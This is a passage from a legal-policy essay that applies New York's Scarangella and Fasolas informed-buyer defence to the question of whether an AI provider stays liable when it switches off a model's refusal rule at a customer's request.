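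Compensation differs from blame because the victim's loss is a fixed sum. If the attack costs the hospital $1 million, it should recover $1 million, not five times that. A court may therefore have to divide the $1 million among the responsible parties, using percentages that add up to 100. These percentages are shares of the payment, not shares of a limited amount of blame.

### The bus company that didn't want an alarm

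A rule in American product law seems to contradict all this, because under it a seller can escape liability when an informed buyer turns down a safety device. The rule comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses*, which New York's highest court decided in 1999. A bus driver was hurt when a colleague reversed a bus into her. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but her employer declined it because it was noisy and the neighbours might complain, and told drivers to sound the horn instead. The injured driver argued that the bus was defective without the alarm.

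The court held that the manufacturer was not liable. DiFiore later restated the three conditions for this defence in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc*. The buyer must know the product and its use thoroughly, and must actually know that the safety device is available. The product must have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the device. And the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the intended use. When all three conditions are met, the buyer is better placed than the manufacturer to decide whether to do without it.

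New York judges take the condition about knowledge literally. In another case there, an employer testified that when he bought a truck he "didn't know" he could have had a reversing alarm, and that was enough to put the defence in doubt.

The court reasoned that a bus without an alarm is not defective if the three conditions hold. In that case, the manufacturer did nothing wrong by selling the bus, so it had no blame to pass on to the bus company. A provider that grants a well-founded exception has a similar defence.

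The security researcher who wants to test a hospital's network would probably meet all three conditions. She knows about and understands the refusal rule. Writing attack code for an authorised test is a normal use that needn't be unreasonably dangerous. With the hospital's permission, she is also well placed to judge whether the test is worth the risk. If she carelessly lost control of the code, it would be reasonable to hold her responsible rather than the provider, as long as the provider had checked her application properly.

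The firm that finds refusals annoying would meet the knowledge condition but would struggle to meet the one about weighing the risks. It knows how much time its engineers lose, but the provider has the records of past misuse. The provider is therefore better placed to decide and can't defend itself by saying the customer made an informed choice.

*Fasolas* shows how broadly a seller might try to apply the rule. Elias Fasolas rented a small open-cab loader for two days. A tree slid past the bucket into the cab and crushed him. The manufacturer sold an optional door kit, a half-inch-thick plastic enclosure, for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company hadn't bought one for this loader, which had cost about $22,000. The manufacturer said the kit wasn't needed for moving soil, and the loader with this bucket was never meant for knocking down trees.

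A jury awarded $1 million and put half of the fault on the rental company, a quarter each on the manufacturer and its distributor, and none on Fasolas. The lower courts refused to let the manufacturer use the *Scarangella* defence, because a rental company has no control over its customers once they drive away and its buyer runs no personal risk. New York's highest court disagreed and ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer and distributor. DiFiore reasoned that a rental company may know its customers well and can choose whom to rent to. She also pointed out that the president of the bus company, who had declined the alarm, didn't work in the bus yard either.

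Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that a manufacturer can't hand its duty to make a safe product to a middleman merely because the middleman knows about the optional equipment. In her view, the informed decision has to come from someone who uses the machine or controls how others use it, and nobody had made sure that Fasolas knew about the door.

An AI provider could be in the same position as the loader manufacturer. Suppose a software company builds a coding assistant on the provider's model, gets the provider to switch off the refusal rule, and sells the assistant to 10,000 customers. The provider might say, as the manufacturer did, that the software company knows its own customers. If the company checks who they are and watches for misuse, it may be able to manage the risk. But if it accepts anyone with a credit card, Rivera's objection seems right.

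Even the majority's reasoning is hard to extend to the people whom many AI safeguards protect. The bus driver worked for the company that had declined the alarm, and Fasolas was a customer of the company that had declined the door. Both companies dealt directly with the people at risk and could have trained or warned them. The firm that asks for attack code has no such relationship with a hospital in another city, so it can't warn the hospital or train its staff. An early release is further still from the New York cases, because the buyer who wants the model in four weeks is asking the provider to leave out a safeguard for every customer, not just for itself.
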